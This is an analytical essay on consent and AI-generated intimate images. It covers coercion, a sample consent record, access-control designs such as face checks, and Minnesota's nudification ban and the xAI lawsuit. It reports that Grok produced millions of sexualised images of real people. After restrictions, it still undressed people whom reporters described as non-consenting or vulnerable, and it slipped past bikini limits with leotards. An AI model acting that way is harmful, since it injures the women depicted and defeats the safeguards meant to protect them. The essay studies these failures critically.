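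When a woman withdraws her consent, the effect depends on the timing. If her partner has not yet generated anything, her withdrawal is completely effective, because she has not agreed to any image he makes afterward. Once the images are on his phone and the company's server, he and the company can delete them, and he can delete any add-on he trained. If he has sent them to two friends with her permission, deletion also depends on the friends, and he may not know what they saved or where. Once the images are published, nobody can be sure of reaching every copy, even if the law requires platforms to remove them.

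The law gives her less protection against the partner himself than she might expect. The European ban concerns generation, and the English creation offence depends on whether she consented when he made the image, so neither makes it an offence for him to keep it after she changes her mind. If he then shares it, her consent to its creation does not protect him, because the sharing offence depends on whether she consented to the sharing.

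A legislature could go further and require him to delete the pictures when she asks. In a private relationship he has invested little in them, so he loses little by deleting them, and she may gain a great deal of peace of mind. A criminal penalty would be too harsh for someone who forgot an old backup, but a court order to delete, with penalties for defying it, would deal with most cases. She still could not verify that he had obeyed, so she has good reason to keep her original permission narrow and leave less to enforce later.

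### Pressure from partners and employers

Critics of consent-centred rules can point out that if the man in case B bullied the woman into signing the record, it may protect him, since he could show it to the police. This worry is realistic, because many of the American students surveyed by Cornelius and colleagues had agreed to send a picture when they did not want to.

A service could reduce the risk of coerced consent by asking for her answer on her own phone, making both of them wait a day, and letting her withdraw without him learning that she was the reason the request failed. A court could treat the record as evidence that she agreed, while still hearing evidence that she was not free to refuse. None of this would stop an abuser who stands behind her while she types. A ban on generated images would not free her from him either, since he could demand a real picture, but it would prevent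 him from using one coerced yes to make hundreds of images. The objection that consent may be coerced is therefore much stronger against broad permission than against permission for a few specified pictures.

An employer's request is easier to judge. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has advised that employees' consent to the use of their data is unlikely to be freely given in most cases, because they depend on their employer. That is enough to rule out a manager in a shop or an office asking an employee for a sexual image.

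What counts as consent is less clear in the sex industry, where making sexual images is the job. A studio might tell a performer that it will hire her only if it can also generate scenes of her that she never filmed. The law could refuse to recognise any consent she gives to an employer, which would be a small prohibition within a rule otherwise based on consent. But some performers may prefer having a scene generated to filming it, and they would lose that choice. The law could instead require studios to offer filming work on the same terms whether or not a performer agrees to generated scenes. This would protect performers who want to refuse and still let others agree.

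### Consent as a formality

Daniel Solove, an American privacy scholar, doubts that consent protects people much, even when nobody pressures them. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), he argued that people rarely read or understand what they agree to, that too many organisations hold their data for anyone to manage their privacy with each one, and that harm often comes from combining pieces of information that seemed harmless when people shared them. In *Murky Consent* (2024), he called most consent in privacy law a fiction.

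Consent to a sexual image differs from most of his examples because hardly anyone gives it hundreds of times a year, and a woman can understand "a topless picture of you" without legal advice. His criticism applies better to the related permissions, such as letting the company keep her photo, train on it or pass it to a contractor. A provider could hide those in its terms of use, which she would probably accept unread.

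Solove would keep a role for consent in the law, but he proposes giving doubtful consent less power and placing duties on companies regardless of what people have agreed to. That would work well here. The woman's consent would permit her partner to make the picture, but the provider would still have to keep it secure, use it only as she would expect and delete it on time. She should never be able to waive those duties just by signing a long document.

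### Agreement that still harms

Women sometimes agree to sex they do not want, perhaps to avoid a partner's bad temper or because they depend on his income. The legal philosopher Robin West argued in *The Harms of Consensual Sex* (1995) that doing this repeatedly can damage a woman's sense that her body is her own and that her wishes count. Joseph Fischel, a scholar of sexuality and law, argues in *Screw Consent* (2019) that sexual assault law needs consent but that consent is a poor guide to what makes sex good or bad.

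The same harm could arise in case B. A woman who wearily agrees each month to pictures she dislikes may come to feel that her likeness is her partner's to play with. Some sexting studies give this some support, suggesting that distress accompanies exchanges people agreed to but did not want. A better consent form would not remove a harm that comes from agreeing.

But West did not propose making such sex a crime, and her argument does not naturally lead to a ban on images. It counts against treating consent as proof that nothing is wrong. A law can use consent to decide whom to punish without claiming that everything it allows is good for people, and a provider can refuse to offer something lawful. Supporters of a ban can still reply that sex matters greatly in most people's lives and generated nudes do not, so banning the images would harm willing couples much less than banning sex would.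 That is true, but it would still harm them somewhat.

### Where intimacy begins

The European list of body parts reflects one view of what is intimate. A woman who always covers her hair in public may feel exposed by a realistic picture of herself bareheaded, and her family may treat it as a scandal, but the ban does not cover that picture. The list does include breasts, which a woman who sunbathes topless may not consider intimate.

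If the definition leaves out an image that the woman depicted considers intimate, nobody needs her consent for it. This is more serious than covering an image she doesn't mind, because under a consent-centred rule she can simply agree to that one. One solution is to let the definition vary with the person, as Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 does. It covers images of someone without clothing of religious or cultural significance if they consistently wear it in public because of their background.

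That approach suits a complaint after the event, when the woman can explain what she wears and why, but it works badly for a filter, because a photo of a bareheaded woman doesn't show whether she normally covers her hair. It could also be unfair to convict a man for an image he had no reason to think was intimate. A fixed list for crimes and filters would address both problems, and complaints could still use a wider definition.

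British ministers are considering harms beyond the present lists. The Ministry of Justice's *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse* (2026) covers images that people use to degrade or humiliate women and girls, including images that are not intimate. One example is an ordinary photo reposted with sexualised comments. The press release does not mention religious dress, but a picture of a woman without her headscarf, posted to shame her, would fit the description.

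### A consent record for case B

The invented record below is narrower than the law requires in several places. It can show what Elena agreed to but not that nobody pressured her, and it is useful only if the provider can check that she is the woman in the photos. The record is also sensitive because it links her name to intimate images, so the provider should store it separately from the pictures and let only a few people open it.

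| Item | What Elena and Tom recorded |
|---|---|
| Person depicted | Elena, aged 34 |
| Person making the images | Tom, her partner |
| Source photos | Two holiday photos that Elena chose herself |
| Content allowed | Up to five still pictures of Elena alone, topless |
| Content refused | Sexual activity, other people, video and her voice |
| Audience | Elena and Tom only, with no posting, sending or showing on a screen |
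| Time to generate | Until 12 December 2026 |
| Time to keep | Until 5 June 2027, when Tom deletes the pictures unless Elena renews her consent |
| Reuse | No further edits, no add-on model and no training on the photos or the results |
| Provider's duties | Delete the source photos and its copies of the pictures within 24 hours |
| How Elena agreed | On her own phone, a day after the request, by typing "I agree to Tom making these pictures of me" |
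| Approval of results | Elena sees each picture first, and Tom deletes any she rejects |
| Withdrawal | At any time and without a reason, by one message to the provider or to Tom, who then stop and delete everything within 24 hours |
| Limits of withdrawal | Elena knows that neither Tom nor the provider can recall a copy that someone else has saved |

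## Can an image generator check that the person depicted agreed?

A provider has to check who gave the consent before relying on a record like Elena's, and many services never try. The best-known result came in the winter of 2025–26, when users on X asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs.

### Grok without a check

Users on X could reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok's public account to change it, and the edited picture would appear in the same thread. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that requests surged on 31 December 2025, when Musk posted a generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

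Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 of these images, one to find women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million showed sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It classed 12,995 as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and scaled this up to about 3 million. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which are unlawful regardless of consent, and this implies about 23,000 such images in total.

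Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that the Center included images of anyone in underwear or swimwear and did not look at what users had asked for. The 3 million figure therefore combines edited photos of real women with pictures of people who do not exist. Some of the real people may also have asked for the pictures themselves, so the figure is not a count of victims.

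X limited image generation through the Grok account to paying users on 8 January. The following week it said that even paying users could no longer prompt the account for "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The limits did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

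Nine reporters tested Grok after these changes for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), and the security company Malwarebytes reports the figures. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts, and in 31 of those 45 the reporter had said that the person was vulnerable or would be humiliated. Five days later it did so for 29 of 43 prompts, even when reporters said that the person had not consented. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused identical prompts. A consent check would have added nothing where the reporter had already told Grok that the person had not consented.

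### What continued after the restrictions

Fontana and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, studied public conversations with Grok from 19 February to 27 March 2026. They could analyse 50,041 in which Grok had generated an image. A vision-language model flagged 2,643 in which a user seemed to have requested a sexualised picture of a real person and received one. A human annotator reviewed them all and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. Excluding the 57 in which users seemed to have requested pictures of themselves, the figure is 2.94%.

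The Center's figure of 65% of images and the Delft researchers' 3% can't be compared to measure how much the restrictions reduced abuse. The Center counted every sexualised picture, including pictures of invented people, while the Delft researchers counted only explicit requests about real people. The Delft researchers also had no data from before the restrictions, so they could not say whether the problem had shrunk.

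Many of the edits were sexual but not nude. Only 42.2% of the conversations involved removing clothes or showing more of the body, and some of those requests were only for an unbuttoned shirt. In 54.1% the user wanted a sexualised outfit, such as a bunny costume, and in 20.2% a different pose or camera angle. A conversation could include more than one of these requests. A bunny costume usually covers the intimate parts on the European list, so a provider that asks about consent only when a picture is legally intimate would not ask about many of these edits.

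About 81% of the people targeted appeared to be women, and 22.7% were private individuals. The second figure is rough, because the software that assigned people's public roles was right only 52% of the time in a validation sample. But people clearly did not have to be famous to be targeted.

X could have prevented some of this without verifying anyone's identity. It knows which account posted a photo, so it could have blocked other users from editing it without the poster's permission. This would not prove who is in the photo, since people post pictures of their friends, but it would have stopped strangers from altering a woman's selfie in the replies. X could also have suspended the nine users who accounted for about a fifth of the confirmed cases, which would have stopped them at least until they opened new accounts.

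### Five ways to control access

A provider that takes consent seriously has to decide how much proof to demand. The designs below run from the weakest to the strictest.

| Design | What it proves | What it misses | What the provider stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tick-box | The user said that the person agreed | Any lie | Perhaps an account name and the time of the click |
| Live face check, for images of oneself only | The user looks like the person in the photo | Pressure, age and the owner of any borrowed body | A face scan or its result, linked to a sexual request |
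| Permission from a verified second person | The person depicted approved this user's request | Pressure and what the user does with the picture later | Two identities and a list of what one allowed the other |
| Licensed performers only | A known adult signed a contract | Pressure at work and scenes the performer did not foresee | Performers' identity documents and contracts |
| Refusal of all sexual images of real people | Nothing, because nobody has to prove anything | Requests that the filter fails to recognise | No consent data |

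Tick-boxes are common on sites that make little effort to prevent abuse, and many sites lack even those. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 popular nudification websites in July 2024. Seven told users, at the age check or before generating an image, that they needed the consent of the person in the photo. Three more stated this only in their terms of service, and ten did not state it at all. Four sites let users start generating images without logging in.

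Gibson and colleagues examined whether the 20 sites were built for consensual use. Nineteen of the 20 specialised in undressing women, and two used phrases such as "your girlfriend". A business that mainly served people who wanted pictures of themselves would have little reason to advertise this way. *It Takes a Forum* found the word "consent" in only one of 3,683 samples of promotional material for such services on Reddit.

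A tick-box has one legal use. If a man ticks it falsely, a prosecutor can use the tick to show that he knew he needed the woman's agreement, which makes it harder for him to claim he reasonably believed he had it. But this works only if the site recorded who ticked the box.

In **a live face check**, the user looks into a camera and software compares their face with the one in the uploaded photo. The check should let through the woman in case A, who wants a picture of herself, and stop the acquaintance in case C, who has only her holiday photos. It would also stop her partner in case B, even though she agreed.

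A 15-year-old would pass a face check against her own photo, so the provider also needs separate proof that the user is an adult and has to refuse anyone whose age is in doubt. The software also has to match everyone in the photo, because a woman who passes the check cannot agree on behalf of the friend standing next to her. About 14% of the Delft conversations targeted more than one person.

**Permission from a verified second person** would cover case B. The woman would pass the face check on her own phone and then approve her partner's request. The closest thing to a large trial was Sora, a video app that OpenAI released in September 2025. According to Michigan Public (2025), new users recorded themselves speaking and filmed themselves from several angles, and could then control whether others made videos of them. Sora tried to block sexual material, so it tested the permission system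 but not its use for intimate images.

OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) adds that people could withdraw this permission at any time and could see every video that used their recorded likeness, including other users' drafts. An intimate-image service should copy that last feature, which would let the woman in case B find out that her partner had exceeded her permission even if he never showed anyone the result.

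Sora offered less protection to people who had not recorded themselves. Michigan Public reported that users could make videos of many celebrities and historical figures without explicit consent. OpenAI restricted videos of public figures only after family estates and an actors' union complained, according to AP (2026). *Forgiveness Before Permission*, a University of Miami law review article, criticizes this approach for leaving individuals and estates to search the internet for misuse themselves.

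OpenAI later also let users upload photos of family and friends if they ticked a box attesting that those people had consented. It applied stricter filters to videos made from these photos, but a person's protection still depended on which feature someone else chose. If a man used his sister's recorded likeness, she had approved it and could see the video, but if he uploaded a photo of her, OpenAI had only his word that she had consented.

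Some people also gave very broad permission. Jake Paul, a boxer and influencer, let the general public make videos with his likeness. Permission that broad may be harmless for comedy clips, but for sexual images it would be far too vague to count as specific consent. OpenAI closed Sora on 26 April 2026, after about seven months. Its safety page gives no figures for how often the permission system failed, so Sora is evidence that a company can build such a system for a mass audience, but not of how well it works.

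**Licensing performers** lets a service check consent carefully once, at the start, instead of on every request. Staff can examine a performer's documents, confirm her age and discuss what she will accept. Users choose from a list of performers and cannot upload photos, so they cannot use a neighbour's holiday pictures. However, the women in cases A and B cannot use such a service for pictures of themselves, and a performer may still dislike a scene that her contract allows.

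**Refusing all sexual images of real people** requires no proof of identity, but the software still has to recognise that the person is real and the image is sexual. X's January rule for the Grok account was this kind of ban, because it applied whether or not the person had agreed. The Delft researchers found all 1,526 cases while the rule was in force.

The other designs share this weakness, because a provider asks for consent only after its software has recognised a request as sexual and as involving a real person. If the software treats the bunny costume as ordinary fancy dress, the user never reaches the face check. A consent-centred rule therefore needs good filters as much as a ban does. Fontana and colleagues recommend that filters examine the whole conversation, including the original photo, any reference pictures and the result, because each edit can look innocent on its own.

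### A million requests

Suppose a service allows sexual images only of the user, enforces this with a live face check, and receives a million requests. In 1% of them, an impostor uploads someone else's photo. The check wrongly passes 0.1% of impostors and wrongly rejects 3% of genuine users. Of the genuine users, 1% were coerced into making the request. These rates are invented, but they show which errors matter most.

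| Who makes the request | Requests | Passed | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impostors | 10,000 | 10 | 9,990 |
| Genuine people under coercion | 9,900 | 9,603 | 297 |
| Genuine people acting freely | 980,100 | 950,697 | 29,403 |

The check refuses 29,700 genuine people in total, or 2,970 for every impostor who gets through. But wrongly refusing someone does much less damage than letting an impostor through. A woman who is wrongly refused can try again or go without the picture, but she could not undo an image that a neighbour made of her. With a tick-box, all 10,000 impostors could have got through by lying.

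Coerced users are a much larger problem than impostors, since about 9,600 of them pass. If one in ten genuine users were coerced instead of one in a hundred, about 96,000 would pass. The software correctly recognises their faces, but a face match doesn't show whether they were free to refuse. A company that spent heavily to halve the rate at which impostors pass would prevent five abusive images. It would do far more good by spending the money on measures for people under pressure, such as a waiting period or a way to cancel without a partner finding out.

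Refusing everyone would stop the ten impostors and protect the 9,603 coerced people from having these particular pictures made. It would also turn away 950,697 people who wanted pictures of themselves and would have passed the check. On these figures, coercion is almost the only reason to prefer a ban to a face check.

The share of successful requests that are abusive depends on who uses the service. In about 96% of the Delft cases, users wrote about the person in the photo as someone else. If 960,000 of the million requests came from such users, and all of them posed as the person depicted, 960 would pass the same check. So would 38,800 of the 40,000 genuine users. About one in 41 successful requests would then be abusive, compared with one in 96,000 in the original example. An error rate that is tolerable for a service used mainly by people who want pictures of themselves could be unacceptable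 on a large social network.

If each impostor could try ten times, with an independent 0.1% chance of passing each time, about 100 would get through instead of ten. A limit on attempts would prevent this, but genuine people need second chances. If their failures were random, one retry would cut the number of genuine people refused from 29,700 to about 900. In practice, many would fail again, because someone who has aged or changed her appearance since the photo will look just as different on the second try. Some groups of users could also be wrongly refused much more often than the 3% average.

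The 0.1% is probably the least reliable figure. A company can easily measure how often its software mistakes one honest person for another, but measuring how often it would accept a determined impostor's forgery is much harder, especially as the tools for imitating faces improve. A provider that advertises a low error rate should therefore say what kind of impostor it tested.

### The privacy cost of proof

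To keep out 10,000 impostors, the service in the example has to scan the face of everyone who makes a request. It also has to analyse the face in every uploaded photo, including photos of women who don't know about the upload. The check therefore processes the neighbour's face without her permission, even though it is meant to protect her. The provider can reduce this intrusion by deleting the facial measurements as soon as it has compared them.

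A leak would be serious even if it included no pictures. People can't change their faces the way they can change a stolen password, and a list of women who had asked for nude images of themselves could expose them to blackmail or punishment. A woman who risks the kind of condemnation Riya faced in Bangladesh might reasonably refuse to give her face and name to a service like this, even if its operator claimed it was secure.

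The most protective design splits the information between two companies. A verification company could check the user's face and age, then send the image provider only a yes or no and a random reference number. The image provider would not learn the user's name and the verification company would not see the picture, so someone who broke into either one would find much less than if a single company held everything. The check could also run on the user's phone, so that no face scan left it, but the provider would then have to trust the phone's result.

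Deleting everything would be safer still, but it conflicts with the European expectation that providers can demonstrate consent. If the woman in case B later says that she never agreed, a provider with no records has no evidence that she did. A reasonable compromise is to delete the face scan at once and keep the terms she approved, the time, and proof that the check succeeded. The provider could encrypt this record and delete it once the deadline for legal claims has passed.

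Verifying that a second person agreed creates the most revealing file, because it links two people and describes what one allowed the other to depict. Prohibiting all sexual images of real adults has the advantage of creating no such files. This advantage grows with the number of companies that would otherwise keep them, since each is another place from which the information could leak.

A register of people who do not want to be depicted would be worse than either. A provider would need some record of their faces to recognise them in uploaded photos, and a register that protected everyone would have to include nearly the whole population. Treating silence as refusal avoids this, because only people who want to give permission have to identify themselves.

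### What the companies forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content". They separately forbid using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". An openly labelled fake might not break the likeness rule, but a sexual one would still break the rule on intimate content.

OpenAI's wording centres on consent, but its safeguards have been stricter. In an earlier letter, which US Senator Jeanne Shaheen published, OpenAI said it had safeguards against all erotic images, not only non-consensual ones, and cited a usage policy that prohibited erotic content across all its tools. Its current policies contain no such general ban for adults, but its generators may still block these images, since a company can block more than its policies forbid.

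According to the letter, OpenAI also compares uploaded images with digital fingerprints from Take It Down, a service run by an American child-protection organisation, although some customers can obtain an exemption. This catches copies of images that someone has already reported. It cannot help the woman in case C, because her holiday photo is innocuous and nobody has reported it.

Google's systems refused the prompts in the Reuters test. But Ding and colleagues cite a WIRED investigation that found people had used Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to strip women in photos down to bikinis. Both findings can be true, because a system may refuse a request that openly describes abuse and accept a milder one for a similar picture.

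X's written rules were no weaker than its competitors'. In January it declared "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity. But in June WIRED found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). The following month, the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*, 2026).

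Neglect may explain more of this record than technical difficulty does. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. European law requires X to assess the risks of its services every year, but none of X's three reports so far mentioned Grok. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new ban as much as it needed to enforce existing law. The European Commission had not yet reached a decision in its investigation of X by early December 2026.

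Her doubt is partly justified, but the older law concerns how very large platforms manage risk and does not apply to a small nudification website. X's competitors refused the same requests with technology from the same year, so X can hardly argue that such requests were impossible to recognise.

### When nobody stands between the user and the model

All these designs work only if a provider receives the request. A face check is part of the service around an image model. The user sends a photo to the company's computers, where software checks the face before the model produces a picture. Someone running an open-weight model himself has no reason to add a check that would stop him, and if the developer included one, he could run the model without it.

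Before releasing a model's files, a developer can still filter the training data or train the model to refuse, but neither safeguard is reliable. Ding and colleagues cite research in which models could generate child sexual abuse material even after developers had filtered the training data. Anyone who has the files can also train the model further.

Websites that host such models can also refuse those built for sexual images of identifiable people, or ask the uploader to prove that the person agreed. That check would happen once, at upload, and would not show whether the person agreed to the pictures that later users make with the model.

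Written policies have done little to keep sexual AI services off at least one mainstream freelance marketplace. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identified 593 listings for such services there, and 87.6% of them broke the marketplace's own policies on pornography and deepfakes. Some sellers offered to train a custom sexual model for the buyer. A man who doesn't know how to run an open-weight model can therefore pay someone who does, without either of them asking the woman in the photo whether she agrees.

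Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) note in *From Celebrities to Anyone* that older face-swapping software required substantial expertise, but newer services and ready-made models have made the barrier remarkably low. This weakens the case for consent checks at large providers, since some of the impostors they turn away will go elsewhere.

But convenience still makes a large difference. Open-weight models were available before December 2025, yet researchers and journalists had seen nothing on the scale of what followed when X put an image editor beneath everyone's photos. One of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues, while Grok made 1.8 million images in nine days. Videos take more work than single pictures, so the comparison is loose, but the gap is very large. A face check may deter people who drift into making such images,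 as several of the perpetrators in Flynn and colleagues' interviews did, even if it would not stop a determined man.

The lack of a provider also benefits the woman in case A. If she runs an open-weight model on her own computer, she can make a picture of herself without giving a company her face, her name or a record of what she wanted. This may be her most private option, and the lack of a provider makes it available both to her and to the acquaintance in case C.

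## Would a complete ban protect people better?

A provider that checks consent has to recognise sexual requests, match faces, establish ages and somehow notice coercion, and it will sometimes fail at each. If the law bans the service completely, the provider has less to get right. Minnesota's legislators voted 197 to 1 for such a ban in spring 2026, according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). A federal appeals court put the law on hold on 2 October.

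### The case for a ban

Coercion is the best reason to prefer a ban. In the invented example of a million requests, a face check let through only ten impostors but about 9,600 coerced people, and better software would barely change the second number.

Mistakes about age are worse. If a consent-based service mistakes a 16-year-old for an adult, it produces an image that consent can't make lawful. A service that never undresses anyone doesn't have to tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. Much of Minnesota's evidence concerns children. The Minnesota Attorney General points out that xAI, by its own account, made over 70,000 reports in 2026 to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects American reports of child sexual abuse material.

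A ban also places less of a burden on victims. Under a consent-centred rule, the woman usually has to testify that she did not agree, and someone has to find the man who made the picture. RAINN, an American organisation against sexual violence, told Minnesota's legislators that more than half of victims don't know who did it. It also shared the account of Mallory Jones, who did not know for over seven months that fakes of her were circulating under her own name on several pornography sites. With a ban on the tool, a victim can sue the company without naming the user or proving that she would have refused.

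According to RAINN, sixteen nudification websites received 200 million visits in the first half of 2024. Not every visit produces an image, but no police force could investigate individual users on that scale, whereas a regulator could sue sixteen site owners if it could find them. The Attorney General compares laws on sharing to putting out buckets in a flooding room when one could stop the leak.

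Lawful uses look few by comparison. Users wrote as if they were the person in the photo in just under 4% of the confirmed Grok cases, and nudification sites mostly advertise undressing other people. This evidence probably understates willing use, since people who want nude pictures of themselves have good reason to make them in private and avoid such sites. But legislators have to decide on the evidence available, and xAI gave the court no count of the protected images that Grok makes.

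Supporters of a ban also argue that the harm is done once the image exists. The Attorney General adds that an online generator always passes the image to someone, namely the user who asked for it. This is a fair reply to the view that only sharing matters, but it doesn't show that consent is irrelevant, because a rule against creating such images without consent would forbid the same image. A ban can still work earlier, because a company that has removed the function never makes the image, while a prosecution begins only after it exists.

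### What Minnesota's law forbids

The law, section 325E.91 of the state's statutes, took effect on 1 August 2026. It defines "nudify" as using software to alter or generate an image so that it shows an intimate part not visible in an original picture of an identifiable person. The result must also be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the body part belongs to the person pictured.

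Anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service must not let users nudify images with it, or nudify images for them. Nobody may advertise such a service.

The word "consent" does not appear in the text published by the Minnesota Legislature. The law makes no exception for consent, and it treats neither consent nor a provider's precautions as a defence. Some news coverage suggests otherwise. *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* (Carmenaty, 2026), for example, describes the penalty as applying to companies that create "nonconsensual" images. Read literally, the law would let the woman in case A sue the company that made the picture she had asked for, because anyone depicted in an unlawfully nudified image has the right to sue, though she would have trouble showing that the picture had injured her.

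A successful claimant can receive up to three times her actual losses, including mental suffering, as well as punitive damages, legal costs and an order to stop. Separately, the attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. This money goes into a state account for victims of crime (Davis and Pampuch, 2026, *Act Summary*).

These penalties make no exception for a service that checks consent. If the million requests in the earlier example had all come from Minnesota, the service with the face check would have produced about 960,000 images, ten of them for impostors, and would face a maximum penalty of about $480 billion. A service that granted every request without checking would face up to $500 billion. No court would impose either sum, but a provider would gain little by checking.

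The law's one exception is for services that require the user's "technical skill", which means a substantial use of individual technological or artistic skill and judgement in controlling the result. This protects someone who edits a photo by hand. But the exception depends on the skill the service requires, however much the user contributes. An artist who spends a week refining a nude self-portrait with a chatbot gets no benefit, because anyone could use the same chatbot to make a nude in seconds. A man who has learned to run an open-weight model with an add-on may be using software that does require skill, in which case its supplier would be exempt. The law may therefore exempt some of the tools that the most determined abusers use.

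### What a ban takes away

The Attorney General argues that willing adults lose only one way of making nude pictures of themselves, because a woman can still take her own and a couple can photograph each other. He cites a case about copy-protected films in which the challengers described a hypothetical teacher who could not lawfully decrypt a DVD to show a class an extract. The court replied that the teacher could use a DVD player with a fast-forward button.

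The two methods give the teacher the same film, but a photograph shows the woman's real body, and if it leaks she cannot truthfully call it a fake. The Attorney General is in effect recommending sexting, and in the pooled surveys of young adults about 15% admitted forwarding someone's sext without consent. A camera also cannot make every picture that people might want. A woman might wish to see herself as she looked before surgery, an artist might put her own body in an impossible scene, and a performer might prefer generating a scene to filming it. Nobody has counted these people, and they may well be few, but a ban on what they want still has to be justified to them.

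Satire is a harder problem for Minnesota's law than the state admits. xAI objected that the law has no exception for images of political, artistic, journalistic or medical value, citing the example of a male politician shown as a shirtless strongman. The Attorney General replied that a satirist could make this picture with conventional editing software. He also argued that the law exempts parody because it covers only images that people would believe.

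The argument about parody confuses believing that the scene happened with believing that the bare chest is the politician's. The statute's test is the second belief. A photorealistic image of a president wrestling a bear is obviously a joke, but the chest may still look convincing. The Attorney General would leave Minnesota's courts to decide whether a man's chest counts as an intimate part. If it does, only his reply about editing software helps, and that limits this kind of satire to people who can use such software or pay someone who can.

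The law may also apply to ordinary editing. The Attorney General says that it does not cover a photo of a competitive swimmer in a Speedo, but does cover software that makes a fully clothed person appear to be wearing one. On that reading, the law would apply to many of the swimwear edits that fall outside the European list of intimate parts. It would also apply to a shop that lets customers upload a photo to see themselves in its swimwear.

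Companies would probably block even more than the law requires. Suppose a provider earns five cents from each harmless edit. A single maximum penalty would cost it as much as refusing ten million of them, so it has a strong incentive to refuse any beach photo, life drawing or medical picture that looks at all doubtful. The Attorney General replies that xAI can identify misuse and switch off the function selectively. That may be true, but it leaves open how many lawful edits would also be blocked. xAI told the court that it would suspend features for users in Minnesota because it feared fines, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection as case proceeds*.

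### The arguments in xAI v. Ellison

xAI sued Keith Ellison, the attorney general, on 27 July 2026. It argues that the law violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech from the government. Under American case law, a rule that restricts speech because of its content has to survive "strict scrutiny", so the state must show that it chose the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling aim. A rule that does not target content faces "intermediate scrutiny". It needs a substantial aim and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Minnesota's chances are much better under the second test.

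xAI argues that a ban on pictures showing certain body parts is plainly a rule about content. The company accepts that the state has a legitimate interest in preventing people from sharing generated nudes without consent, but says that existing laws, including Minnesota's own deepfake law and the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, serve that interest with less restriction. According to Fortune (2026), xAI also objects that the ban covers images the depicted person agreed to or even created, and that it has no "safe harbor" for companies that try in good faith to prevent abuse. A rule that met these objections would be close to a consent-centred one, although xAI's own terms forbid users to nudify real people at all.

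The Attorney General answers that the law regulates what a tool can do. He cites a court's remark that selling lock picks for breaking into bookshops is different from reading the books. He also argues that users create the images, so xAI is not speaking when Grok makes one. Nor, he argues, can xAI defend those users' rights, because it bans them, and has sued some, for conduct that it says the Constitution protects.

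The lock pick is a poor comparison because it opens a door whatever is behind it, while a generator breaks this law only if its picture shows particular parts of a particular person. It is hard to state that rule without mentioning content. Treating users as the authors could also cause the state trouble later, because if users alone create the pictures, xAI could claim protection under Section 230. That federal law protects online services from liability for content that other people supply, and Minnesota's statute leaves that protection in place.

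Even so, xAI has a difficult case to make. It wants the court to strike down the whole law, so it has to show that the unconstitutional applications, such as those affecting couples, satirists and swimwear shops, are substantial compared with the legitimate ones. The state can point to sexual images of children, which have no constitutional protection, and to images made to abuse adults.

The US Justice Department also intervened, on 18 August. It argued that Minnesota's law reaches further than federal law but did not take a side on whether the court should suspend it, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*.

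### What the courts have decided

All four rulings so far concern whether Minnesota may enforce the law while the case continues.

| Date in 2026 | Court | What xAI wanted | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July | District court | An emergency order before the law took effect | Refused | xAI had waited nearly three months |
| 4 September | District court | Suspension for the length of the lawsuit | Refused | No proof of irreparable harm, and the public interest favoured the state |
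| Reported 9 September | District court | Suspension during the appeal | Refused | The same reasons |
| 2 October | Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit | Suspension during the appeal | Granted | None given |

In his first *Order* (2026), Judge Donovan Frank wrote that xAI's delay suggested the harm was not immediate. In September he went further, concluding that the likely harms and the public interest both weighed heavily in the state's favour, according to the Attorney General's Office. But he did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment, and he left open a permanent injunction for xAI later (MLex, 2026). A few days after that ruling, he again refused to block the law, this time while xAI appealed (Miller, 2026, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*).

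The appeals court's order was a single sentence, so its reasoning is unclear. The judges may think xAI will probably win on free speech, since courts normally consider a party's chance of winning before they suspend a law. Or they may have disagreed with Frank only about the harm to xAI while the case continues. The order may not protect other companies, because xAI had asked Frank to stop the state from enforcing the law against xAI, though MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) and other reports describe the whole law as on hold. No court has yet said whether a ban of this kind needs an exception for consent.

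### Do bans reduce supply?

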